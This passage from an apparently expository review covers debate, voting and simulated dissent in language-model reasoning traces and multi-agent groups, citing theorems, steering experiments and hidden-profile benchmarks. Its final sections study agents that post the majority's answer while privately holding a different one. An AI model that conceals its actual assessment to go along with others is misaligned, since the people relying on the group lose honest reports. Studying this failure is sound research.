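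A model should be more likely to overlook facts in a prompt when the prompt is longer or contains more irrelevant detail. If dissent works by making the model go back to the prompt, it should help most with long, cluttered prompts. If it helps just as much with short prompts, where the model has little to overlook, the benefit probably comes from something else, such as the extra computation.

### Why five voices are not five opinions

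Averaging several estimates helps when their errors partly cancel, as in the example of Newton's *Principia*. Suppose each of n estimates has variance s², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[n·s² + n(n − 1)·ρ·s²]/n² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression for votes on whether an answer is right. The average of five independent estimates (ρ = 0) has 0.20 of the variance of one estimate. With ρ = 0.6, the average of five has 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of that variance, about the same as averaging one and a half independent estimates. Adding more estimates with the same ρ can't reduce the variance below 0.6 of the original.

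A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for separate runs of one model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models rated the same item repeatedly on one benchmark, making ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Voices in a reasoning trace might be even more alike, because each continues a text that the others have shaped. Batra and colleagues found that three copies of a model had roughly one independent opinion between them after debating, while copies that reflected alone stayed more independent.

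Instructions to disagree could lower the correlation. *TRACE* (2026) argues that an added agent helps only to the extent that it reduces the correlation, and describes self-critique as "debate with a mirror". It leaves open when assigned roles give copies of one model the benefits of really different starting points. Lower correlation isn't enough by itself. An objector that picks numbers at random will be uncorrelated with everyone else, but its estimates will have a much larger variance, so the formula, which assumes equal variances, won't apply.

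Averaging also does not remove errors that all the voices share. If all five leave out the clocks going forward, they will all give the same wrong answer, seven and a half hours.

### The "Debate or Vote" theorem

The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that voices improve one another. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a mathematical model of debate among similar agents and proves that, in this model, debate does not raise an agent's expected accuracy.

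Each agent holds a positive weight for every possible answer. Call the weight of the correct answer α₁ and the sum of all the weights S. The agent gives the correct answer with probability p = α₁/S, which the model treats as its belief in that answer. (Formally, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, then draws an answer from those probabilities.) In each round it sees the latest answers of m agents, itself included, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If the average belief of those m agents equals its own, then m·p of the answers it sees will be correct on average, and its expected new belief is

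(α₁ + m·p)/(S + m) = (p·S + m·p)/(S + m) = p.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. Individual debates can raise or lower the belief, but the average belief across debates stays at its starting value.

The theorem also covers an agent that rereads only its own previous answer, which is the case closest to a single trace. Suppose the right answer has weight 3 and a wrong one has weight 2, so the agent answers correctly with probability p = 0.6. Rereading a correct answer raises its belief in the right answer to 4/6, and rereading a wrong one lowers it to 3/6. Its average belief is still 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, so rereading changes the agent's confidence without making it right more often.

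A vote can still improve accuracy. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two options, their majority is right about 68% of the time, before any debate. Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks. A single agent averaged 72%, a majority vote 77%, and the best form of debate 74%. The vote's lead came mainly from two sets of mathematics problems, and a two-round debate did about as well on the other five benchmarks. These were small models without long reasoning traces, so the experiment only indirectly supports applying the theorem to reasoning models.

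### What would have to fail for dissent to help

The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, and that right and wrong answers carry equal weight. It also assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it listens to, and that no information arrives from outside.

Giving the agents different beliefs would not be enough to improve the group's average belief. When better and worse agents listen to one another, the worse ones tend to improve and the better ones to decline. Choi and colleagues extend their result to the pooled belief of unlike agents who all hear one another. If every agent starts with the same total weight, the group's average belief stays the same in expectation.

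Giving right answers more influence helps. In one test, Choi and colleagues let any agent that reached the correct answer keep it from then on. After five rounds of debate, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in the ordinary version. This method is impractical because it requires the answer key, but it shows how much a reliable signal of correctness could help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that confidence can provide such a signal if agents are more confident when they are right. It also finds that more varied first answers improve the chance of starting with a correct one, without changing what debate does afterwards. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets the theorem from *Debate or Vote* beside one by Hu and colleagues (2025), under which debate can beat a majority vote given different assumptions, including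 a correct "seed" among the first answers. The human committees that chose a pilot also did much better when one member was right from the start.

The assumption that matters most for a reasoning trace is that agents ignore reasons. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, drop it. In their version, an agent that has read the debate also adds an amount of weight b, which it divides among the answers according to its own critique. Let q be the average share of b that goes to the right answer. If each answer the agent sees still adds 1, its expected belief changes by

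b(q − p)/(S + b + m).

With the weights 3 and 2, b = 1 and m = 1, a critique with q = 0.8 raises the expected belief from 0.60 to about 0.63. A critique with q = 0.5 lowers it to about 0.59. The critique helps only if it favours the right answer more strongly than the agent already does. A critique with q = 0.8 would therefore harm a model whose belief in the right answer is already 0.9. (In a different model, with two options, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, require that reconsideration reach the right answer more than half the time and that agents not withhold dissent too often.)

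The total weight S grows each round, so even a good critique moves the belief less the later it comes, and Liu and colleagues' guaranteed minimum gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The agents' answers also become more alike over the rounds. If reasoning traces behave similarly, the first few objections should provide most of the benefit.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on pairs of the models' own conflicting solutions, rewarding correct final answers, and found that this improved both debate and solitary reasoning. This is consistent with the data-processing limit because the rewards added outside information during training, and the weights retained it.

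In the train example, the formula also separates automatic contradiction from an objection based on a relevant fact. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a voice always contradicts the model's answer. The voice favours the right answer only when the model was wrong, so q = 1 − p. This exceeds p only if p is below one half. Automatic contradiction therefore harms any model that is usually right. An objection that recalls the clock change can have a much higher q, because the fact supports six and a half hours whichever answer the model gave first.

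## Studies of disagreement in reasoning traces

In theory, an objection helps a model only if it favours the right answer more strongly than the model already does. Kim and colleagues studied whether disagreement helps in real traces. They counted conversational behaviour in the traces of two reasoning models, manipulated a conversational feature inside a third, and trained two small models on written dialogues. They argue that reasoning models do better partly because they simulate a discussion among different perspectives, which they call a "society of thought".

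### Counting conversational behaviour

The first study tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four instruction-tuned models, which follow requests but have no special training in long reasoning. The models were given 8,262 problems from existing benchmarks, covering logic, mathematics, science, murder mysteries and instruction following. The most informative comparisons are between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 and between QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B, because the models in each pair share a base model.

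Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, counted four behaviours in each trace: questions followed by answers, shifts to a different idea or approach, expressions of disagreement or correction, and reconciliations of conflicting views. Only the third, "conflict of perspectives", is simulated dissent. The adjusted difference in the table is the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of traces that show a behaviour more than once. It compares traces on the same problem and adjusts for their length.

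| Behaviour | R1 vs V3: average count | Adjusted difference | QwQ vs Qwen: average count | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 6.7 vs 3.1 | 34.5 | 6.7 vs 2.4 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 3.5 vs 1.1 | 21.3 | 5.4 vs 0.8 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 3.2 vs 1.5 | 1.2 | 5.3 vs 1.0 | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 2.0 vs 0.6 | 19.1 | 2.5 vs 0.4 | 34.4 |

The exception is the 1.2 for conflict in DeepSeek-R1, which is small enough to be due to chance. Its traces contained about twice as many conflicts as DeepSeek-V3's, but they also contained more of almost everything. The judge separately counted statements that give or clarify information, and DeepSeek-R1 produced one conflict for about every nine of these, compared with one for every five or six in DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B did contradict itself more often by this measure, with one conflict for every five statements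 compared with one for every seven in Qwen-2.5-32B. The evidence that reasoning models are unusually argumentative for their length therefore comes from one of the two pairs. (The adjustment might hide a real difference, since an objection that opens a new line of reasoning also makes the trace longer.)

The judge's counts of conflict agreed well with a human rater's, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower for the other three behaviours, between 0.63 and 0.74. So the judge and the rater recognised roughly the same passages as disagreement, but neither checked whether an objection was true or contained anything new.

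Conflict was generally more common on harder problems. Traces averaged 6.0 conflicts on a set of graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on simple true-or-false expressions. One exception was a set of logical deductions, which the judge rated easiest of all. Its traces averaged 3.1 conflicts, about as many as those for a set of difficult probability problems.

### Counting voices

Kim and colleagues also asked the judge how many distinct perspectives each trace contained. For each one, the judge filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, described the perspective's expertise, and marked which passages belonged to it. By these measures, perspectives differed more from one another in reasoning models' traces than in the other models' traces, especially in agreeableness and neuroticism, but they differed less in conscientiousness.

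To validate the method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 transcribed conversations from public debates and had the judge work out who said what. It assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The average is 73% when weighted by the number of perspectives the judge found in model traces.

This is good evidence that the judge can separate speakers when a text has several. However, every conversation in the test had at least two speakers, so the test can't measure how often the judge would find several voices in one person's words. The judge's instructions make that mistake likely because they list words such as "but" and "wait" as signs of a new perspective, along with a change from calculating to verifying. By that standard, someone who adds up a column of figures and then checks the total has two perspectives.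 Recordings of individual people thinking aloud would be a useful control.

Diversity of personality or expertise is also a poor measure of information. The five experts the judge identified in a chemistry trace included a "Planner/Executor" and a "Critical Verifier", which are roles in solving a problem rather than bodies of knowledge. A trace can score highly by alternating between such roles without mentioning any new facts. If the judge finds only one voice, the diversity score is zero by definition, however many facts the trace contains.

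### What the objections contained

In the published chemistry example, the task is to find the product of a series of reactions. At one point DeepSeek-R1 recalls that a related benzene compound forms a reactive molecule, o-xylylene, when treated with sodium iodide. It then objects that the compound in the question is not benzene, but reasons that this compound could form o-xylylene anyway.

This example contains all three kinds of unshared information that a model can surface: a reaction recalled from the weights, a prompt detail repeated in the objection, and a consequence derived in the last step. The objection may well have prompted the derivation, but the model recalled the reaction before the objection, in a passage where the judge found no disagreement.

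Dissent helped less in the second example. Asked to rewrite "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", DeepSeek-R1 produced a trace in which the judge found seven perspectives. The model made one useful objection, that a draft had added "deep-seated" to the original. It then proposed "I hurled my hatred into the flames", considered about ten alternatives, objected to several of them, and returned to the same sentence. After a draft ending with "the blazing fire", it wrote "Wait, that's not a word", although every word in the draft is ordinary English. The judge still counted this mistaken objection as a conflict.

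DeepSeek-V3 handled the same request in one paragraph, which the judge attributed to a single voice. It also chose "hurled" and "flames". These are only two examples, and a rewriting task has no single right answer, but they show that objections within a single trace can vary widely in value.

### Which behaviours went with correct answers

Kim and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how much of the reasoning models' advantage came from conversational behaviour. One regression estimates how many more times a behaviour occurs in reasoning models' traces. Another estimates how accuracy changes with each occurrence, holding the other behaviours and trace length constant. Multiplying the two estimates gives the behaviour's direct contribution to the advantage.

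Reasoning models' traces contained 2.76 more conflicts on average, and each additional conflict went with accuracy 0.6 percentage points lower. The contribution of conflict is therefore

2.76 × (−0.6) ≈ −1.7 percentage points.

The same calculation gives about −2.0 points for perspective shifts, +3.6 for questions and answers, and +8.0 for a group of "positive" roles, mostly expressions of agreement. Social behaviour added about 7 points overall, but the gain came from asking questions and agreeing rather than from disagreeing.

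Dissent may not have made the answers worse. A model may contradict itself because its solution is going badly, and write "Yes, that makes sense" because it has already found the answer. The regressions compare traces on the same problem, but they can't separate the effects of a behaviour from the circumstances that produced it. They also don't support the idea that conflict caused the higher accuracy.

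The overall share of the accuracy advantage that comes from social behaviour is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues put it at more than 20% in the full paper, but at over 60% in a differently worded abstract on Google's research site. The paper also gives two values for the part of the advantage that none of the measured behaviours explain. The value in the text is 0.06, which implies a social share of about 57%, while the value in a table is 0.253, which implies about 24%. The abstract they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives no percentage.

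### Steering a marker of surprise

Counting behaviour in finished traces can't show what causes what, so Kim and colleagues also intervened inside a model. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list by adding a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call each pattern a feature and usually label it by looking at the texts in which it is active. Some features seem to correspond to recognisable things, such as a topic or a turn of phrase.

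The experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had derived from DeepSeek-R1, and a dictionary of 32,768 features for one of its middle layers. From the features that mostly occur in conversation and near the start of a sentence, Kim and colleagues chose number 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!" and which a language model had labelled as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. To steer the model, they added this feature's pattern d to the list of numbers h at every token:

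h′ = h + s·d.

A positive strength s amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The experiment used 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1% of the puzzles without steering, 54.8% with the feature amplified, and 23.8% with it suppressed.

The 28-point gain from steering feature 30939 is the paper's strongest evidence that something associated with conversation can improve reasoning. To check that the gain did not come from steering in general, Kim and colleagues steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features did better by about 4 percentage points, a statistically reliable difference but much smaller than 28 points, so most of the gain seems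 to depend on something particular to feature 30939.

The steering also changed how the model reasoned, and the changes were uneven.

| Change from the unsteered model | Feature suppressed | Feature amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3.3 points | +27.7 points |
| Conflicts per trace (adjusted for length) | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Verifications per trace (not adjusted) | −2.3 | +5.8 |

If conflict were the main cause of the improvement, removing 1.3 conflicts should have lowered accuracy about as much as adding 1.1 raised it. The drop was far smaller, even though accuracy had plenty of room to fall. Verification, which here means checking a result against the target, tracks accuracy somewhat better than conflict does. A model that checks more of its sums will catch more mistakes, whether or not the checking sounds like a conversation.

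In a second structural equation model, four problem-solving behaviours (verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target) accounted for about 22% of the effect of steering. Kim and colleagues describe the rest as a direct effect, which in this kind of analysis means only that the four counts do not explain it. Longer traces could explain part of it, because more attempts should lead to more solutions in a puzzle that rewards search. The accuracy comparison does not control for length, and in the published example the unsteered model writes one short paragraph while the steered model tries one combination after another.

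In that example, the steering helped to surface a consequence that the model hadn't yet derived from the information in the prompt. The prompt supplied the numbers 46, 54, 52 and 77 and the target 75. Early in its trace, the steered model calculated that 46 + 54 is 100. Later it described 52 − 77 as negative and possibly unhelpful. It added 100 and −25 to reach 75 only after a long further search.

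Countdown prompts are so short that models have little opportunity to overlook a fact in them, although in the suppressed version of the same example, the model listed 54 twice and left out 52. A puzzle with four numbers is a poor substitute for a long prompt with one decisive sentence among many irrelevant ones, and it hardly tests a model's recall of facts from its weights. The improvement on Countdown is evidence about search and checking, and it gives little reason to expect a similar improvement on hidden-profile tasks.

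Kim and colleagues also report that steering activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, even after adjusting for length. The feature labels make this result hard to interpret. Feature 26139 is described as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" in their list of personality features and as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties" in their list of expertise features, with identical activation figures in both. Since the task was arithmetic, the second description seems more likely to be accurate. The expertise list also includes a feature labelled as discussion of alternative medicine, which was active before any steering. More active features may mean more varied processing, but they aren't good evidence that the model simulated different experts.

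### Training on dialogues and monologues

In the third set of experiments, Kim and colleagues tested whether models learn to argue with themselves when training rewards only correct answers (90% of the reward) and correct formatting (10%). They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no previous instruction tuning, on Countdown puzzles. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common. Perspective shifts also became more common until about step 160, then declined.

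Reconciliation hardly increased. Kim and colleagues suggest that the approaches were competing rather than combining. Countdown may offer little to reconcile, because the model can discard any sum that misses the target. In the evacuation task, by contrast, the village leaders have to combine what they know about the river with what they know about the dam.

One trace from step 120 shows how the number of conflicts can rise without any new information. The model had to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. The judge found two personas, one trying out sums and one assessing progress with remarks such as "Again, no luck". The model tried eight sums, concluded that the puzzle might be impossible and gave no solution. But the puzzle does have a solution:

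44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14.

All eight attempts used only addition and subtraction, although the standard prompt for the task allows multiplication and division. Only four attempts were distinct, because two sets of three each repeated the same sum in a different order. The assessing voice said they needed to rethink their approach, but neither voice suggested multiplying. This resembles the failure Stasser and Titus described in human groups, but the cause must be different, since both voices had access to the same prompt.

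The judge counted eight conflicts and eight verifications in this trace, all in the passages that tried the sums. It apparently counted each failed sum as both a conflict and a verification. A rise in "conflict" during training on Countdown may therefore largely be a rise in statements that a sum does not equal the target.

In a further experiment, models learned to imitate examples before reinforcement learning. Some learned from dialogues in which two to four characters with different personalities solved a problem together, and others from monologues with solutions to the same problems. Every example in both sets ended with a correct answer.

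| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Dialogue training sped up learning in both of these very small models, but its advantage lasted only in Llama. In Qwen, the two versions ended up with similar accuracy. In Llama, the gap grew, and the monologue version levelled off at around 18%. A caption in the paper describes the versions as converging in both models, which does not fit the Llama figures in the text.

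Since the problems and answers were the same, something about the form of the examples must have mattered, though not necessarily disagreement. The speakers disagree in only one of the three published dialogues, where the first wrongly discards a pair of numbers and the second corrects the mistake. The matching monologue doesn't contain this mistake, so dialogue training may have helped by showing the model how to recover from errors, which a monologue could also do. Training on monologues with the same errors and corrections would help to separate these explanations.

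Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to judging political claims, using 23,299 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Models that had first imitated Countdown dialogues learned this task faster than models with no such preparation. Recalling facts from the weights should matter most in this experiment, but it had no monologue condition, so practice with any kind of written reasoning might have sped up learning just as much. The researchers measured only accuracy, not whether the models recalled more facts.

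### Interpreting the results

Kim and colleagues conclude that conversational structure may be part of how these models explore possible solutions, and that it does not appear to be merely stylistic. They take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one computational mind's simulation of such a discussion. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark drew the much stronger conclusion that language models "are becoming alive", in the sense that hard problems require them to simulate other perspectives and minds. None of the experiments requires that interpretation. Habits of checking and searching learned from human conversation would explain most of the same results.

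James Evans, one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat that staging a debate isn't enough, because the participants need different views and dispositions that make debate inevitable. That fits the experiments on human committees, where members who truly preferred different candidates did better than members who agreed. But the paper doesn't test this condition directly, which would require comparing dialogues whose characters hold different views with equally long dialogues whose characters hold the same one.

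The results may also not hold for current models. Kim and colleagues studied models released by 2025, and repeating the work on the strongest models of late 2026 would be difficult. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) discusses frontier models whose original chains of thought are hidden, so most outside researchers see only a summary or the final answer. Comparisons with and without reasoning are also harder. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, report that users can no longer switch reasoning off in flagship models.

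Their results also show that the measured benefit of written reasoning depends heavily on the baseline. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested, a commercial model with reasoning switched off, gained only 2.7 percentage points from written reasoning over its answers to a direct request. The gain was 16.0 points over answers that they started for the model and cut off after a few words. A model asked for a direct answer may reason anyway, which makes the benefit of reasoning look smaller.

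Hidden traces are a particular problem for research on dissent because final answers omit much of the relevant material. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted reasoning steps by type of thinking, using a scheme from education that runs from remembering to creating. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in reasoning traces but only 5.4% in final outputs. Not all evaluation is disagreement, but someone who reads only the output would miss most of both.

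Even when a trace is complete, someone still has to check whether its objections are true. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that software cannot mechanically check reasoning in ordinary language, so researchers rarely test directly whether it is valid. Countdown is a partial exception because anyone can redo the arithmetic, which shows that the two voices at step 120 gave up on a puzzle that had a solution.

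## Hidden-profile experiments with groups of language models

HiddenBench contains 65 hidden-profile tasks, including the village evacuation. Unlike Countdown prompts, these tasks are long enough to hide a fact in. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) report how 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families performed on all 65.

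GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 57 after screening them with GPT-4.1 agents. The other eight tasks are handmade or come from human experiments. Each group has three or four agents, all running the same model, and each agent holds exactly one private fact. The score is the share of agents that choose the right option.

After discussion, 30.1% of agents chose correctly, averaged over the 15 models, whereas single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Discussion still helped most models. Before it, only 8% to 22% of agents were right, depending on the model. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best groups, at 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for the same model with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. A model's accuracy with all the facts poorly predicted how well its groups would do.

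People also struggled with these tasks. On three of them, 12.5% of participants were right before a 15-minute group chat and 38.5% were right after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts.

### Facts that never come out

A group can fail because its members don't state their facts or because they don't use the facts they hear. Li and colleagues separated these causes by making every agent put all its information into its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the models could use the facts once an agent had stated them. Adding a secretary, which summarised the discussion after each round but couldn't include facts that nobody had mentioned,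 helped less, with accuracy of 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The starting accuracy of 3.7% is oddly low. GPT-4.1's results for groups of three and four imply an accuracy of about 34% over the whole benchmark, so either the 18 tasks were unusually hard or the discussions ran under harsher conditions. The 89-point gain therefore probably overstates how much forced disclosure would raise accuracy across all 65 tasks, which makes the final accuracy of 92.6% more useful than the gain.

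Asking agents to share information was less effective than forcing them to. On the three handmade tasks, GPT-4.1 groups given cooperative prompts had an accuracy of 20% to 24%. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% for agents given all the facts. Longer discussions did not solve the problem either. Accuracy was 10.8% after 5 rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, although with only three tasks the drop between 15 and 20 rounds could be due to chance.

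Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, found the same failure to share information in newer models. Groups running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discussed the HiddenBench tasks for two rounds, and their majority vote was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the same model with all the facts. Only 1.7% of the private facts appeared in full in any message. That count relied on matching text, so it missed paraphrases, but the discussions still seem to have conveyed little useful information. Another instance of the model that read the whole transcript was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% for an instance that read only the task description and the options.

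The instruction that helped most in these natural discussions did not mention disagreement. Imel and colleagues told agents to state their concrete observations before recommending anything. With this instruction, a reader of the Llama-3.1-8B agents' transcripts was right 55.9% of the time, up from 30.8%. Asking the agents for a full, careful reply instead raised this only to 38.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. The request for observations had no clear effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

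Larger groups may have more trouble because more agents have to speak up. Li and colleagues found that discussion added 35 points to GPT-4.1's accuracy in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, with groups of six gaining 20 points and groups of five only 6. Each size also had its own tasks, and each size above four had only five, so the comparison does not isolate group size.

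### Telling agents to disagree

Li and colleagues also tested assigned dissent by instructing some of the four agents to take an adversarial stance. The table gives the share of agents that chose correctly after discussion.

| Model | No dissenters | One | Two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 36.1% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
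| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 30.6% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Adding one dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's by about two thirds. A fifth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, scored 66.7% without dissenters and did best with three, at 77.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that a dissenter can break up premature agreement in some groups but can disrupt others that already coordinate well.

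That may be right, but the scores don't show whether dissent brought out more private facts. GPT-4.1 groups started at 23.3% and improved, while Gemini-2.5-Flash groups started at 88.9% and got much worse. Automatic contradiction could produce a similar pattern without bringing out any private facts, because it tends to help groups that are usually wrong and harm those that are usually right.

These results also rest on only three tasks and seem sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In a separate test on the same tasks, Li and colleagues prompted all the GPT-4.1 agents to be "conflictual" or "very conflictual". Accuracy was 1.7% with the first prompt and 25.8% with the second, compared with 37.5% for the four adversarial agents in the table. The doubling from a single dissenter is therefore weak evidence for a general rule.

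A more successful protocol had two exchange rounds, in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. On the same 18 tasks as the forced-disclosure test, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Li and colleagues did not test fact-sharing and doubt separately. But forced disclosure, which didn't require agents to express doubt, led to even higher accuracy for GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, so sharing facts probably accounts for most of the gain.

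*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the parts. Its system steers a discussion by choosing the next move and the next speaker. It can challenge the leading answer, ask a dissenter to explain, request a new fact, or invite the agent that has spoken least to contribute evidence. Across 12 models, the version that chose moves by fixed rules averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns.

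The researchers then removed one move at a time. Accuracy fell most without the invitation to the quietest agent, and substantially without the request for a new fact. Removing the challenge had a modest effect. Removing the request to explain a disagreement had the least effect and sometimes raised accuracy slightly. The challenge also asks for contradictory evidence, so these results don't fully separate the effects of dissent and inquiry. They still suggest that groups whose members hold different facts benefit more from someone asking for a missing fact than from someone attacking the current answer.

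### What a bare objection leaves out

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example that helps explain why sharing facts matters more than sharing probabilities. A customer has ordered one of two types of connector, and one type has arrived. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent should put the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. The agents can find out whether the connectors match by telling each other the types, but not by exchanging these probabilities.

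The general measure of this loss compares two levels of uncertainty. Let Y be the answer, S the shared information, U all the private evidence, and P the probabilities that the agents would correctly calculate from their own evidence. The information lost by reporting only probabilities is

H(Y|S,P) − H(Y|S,U),

where H(Y|S,P) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows S and P. In the connector example, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so the reports lose everything that matters. In a test with 60 combinations of orders and products, pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer 44 times. Passing on the specifications gave the right answer all 60 times.

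An objection such as "I doubt that these match" is like a probability report in words, because it conveys the speaker's confidence but leaves out the connector. This omission matters less inside a single trace, where both connector types are already in the context window and the doubt might lead the model to recheck them. In a group, the doubt has to prompt someone else to state a fact.

A question can do this more directly. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent held a table of yes-or-no entries and another knew which entry they needed. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the final answer was right in all 100 cases when the second agent asked first, and in 74 when the first agent had to send entries without knowing the request. Asking first lost its advantage when the table was small and a compact code could fit all of it into one message. The advantage also depended on the agents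 asking, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, left the request out in 32 of 50 exchanges.

### Agents that go along with the majority

An agent may also disagree without saying so. Mansuri and colleagues model this by distinguishing the public answer an agent posts to the group from the private answer it gives in a separate query, after being told that nobody will see the reply. Their model represents each answer only as right or wrong.

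In each round, an agent compares its private answer with the other agents' latest public answers. If most match, it posts its private answer. If most differ, it posts the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. After withholding its answer, it privately adopts the majority's answer with probability a, the internalization rate.

Agents that post their own answer may reconsider it. They do so with probability ρ if all the others disagree, and proportionally less often if only some do. When an agent reconsiders, it ends up with the right answer with probability r. The net correction rate is the difference between landing on the right answer and landing on the wrong one:

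γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1).

Now suppose that almost everyone is wrong and a small share Z of the agents is privately right. Nearly all the agents they see are wrong. A fraction c of them withhold, and a fraction a of those adopt the wrong answer, so Z loses caZ. The rest post the right answer, but some of them reconsider and go wrong, which costs another (1 − c)ρ(1 − r)Z. Meanwhile, their posts make up a share (1 − c)Z of what the wrong agents see. This leads some wrong agents to reconsider and get it right, which adds (1 − c)ρrZ. The new share is

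Z[1 − ca − (1 − c)ρ(1 − r) + (1 − c)ρr] = Z[1 − ca + (1 − c)γ].

The right minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca. Adding cγ to both sides gives γ > c(γ + a), so the minority grows when c is below

c* = γ/(γ + a).

(In the full model, agents see posts from the previous round. This changes how fast the minority grows but not the threshold.)

Suppose ρ = 0.5, r = 0.8 and a = 0.6. Then γ is 0.3 and the threshold c* is 0.3/0.9, or one third. If agents withhold 20% of the time, the correct minority grows by a factor of 1 − 0.12 + 0.24 = 1.12 each round, so it goes from 5% to 5.6% in the first round. If they withhold half the time, the factor is 0.85 and the minority shrinks to 4.25%. But if agents rarely come to believe what they post, with a = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the minority can survive even when agents withhold half the time.

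The derivation assumes a large group, whereas the experiments used groups of four or five. Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on HiddenBench, their own hiring task, and two adapted benchmarks, one on medical diagnosis and one on questions that require linking several facts. On the first three, groups gained less from discussion the further their estimated withholding rate was above their own c*. On the linked-fact questions, the relationship was unclear. Telling agents to state their honest answer even if everyone else disagreed reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion.

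To test whether withholding caused the losses, the researchers replaced the agents' public answers in four models. The gain from discussion almost disappeared when they replaced every agent's post with the visible majority's answer. Replacing each post with the agent's private answer raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models were already posting their private answers, so hidden disagreement could not explain much of their failure.

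### Is the private answer a belief?

Mansuri and colleagues obtain a model's private answer in one call and its public answer in another, with the same information but different instructions. A difference between the two answers could reflect concealment or only the change in instructions. They do not claim that the private answer shows what the model believes.

The method of asking also affects the estimates. If one reply contains both answers, the private answer has often not yet moved to the majority, so the round counts as withholding without internalization. With separate calls, the same kind of round can count as internalization. The estimate of c is fairly stable between the two methods, but the estimates of a, ρ and r are not, and c* depends on all three.

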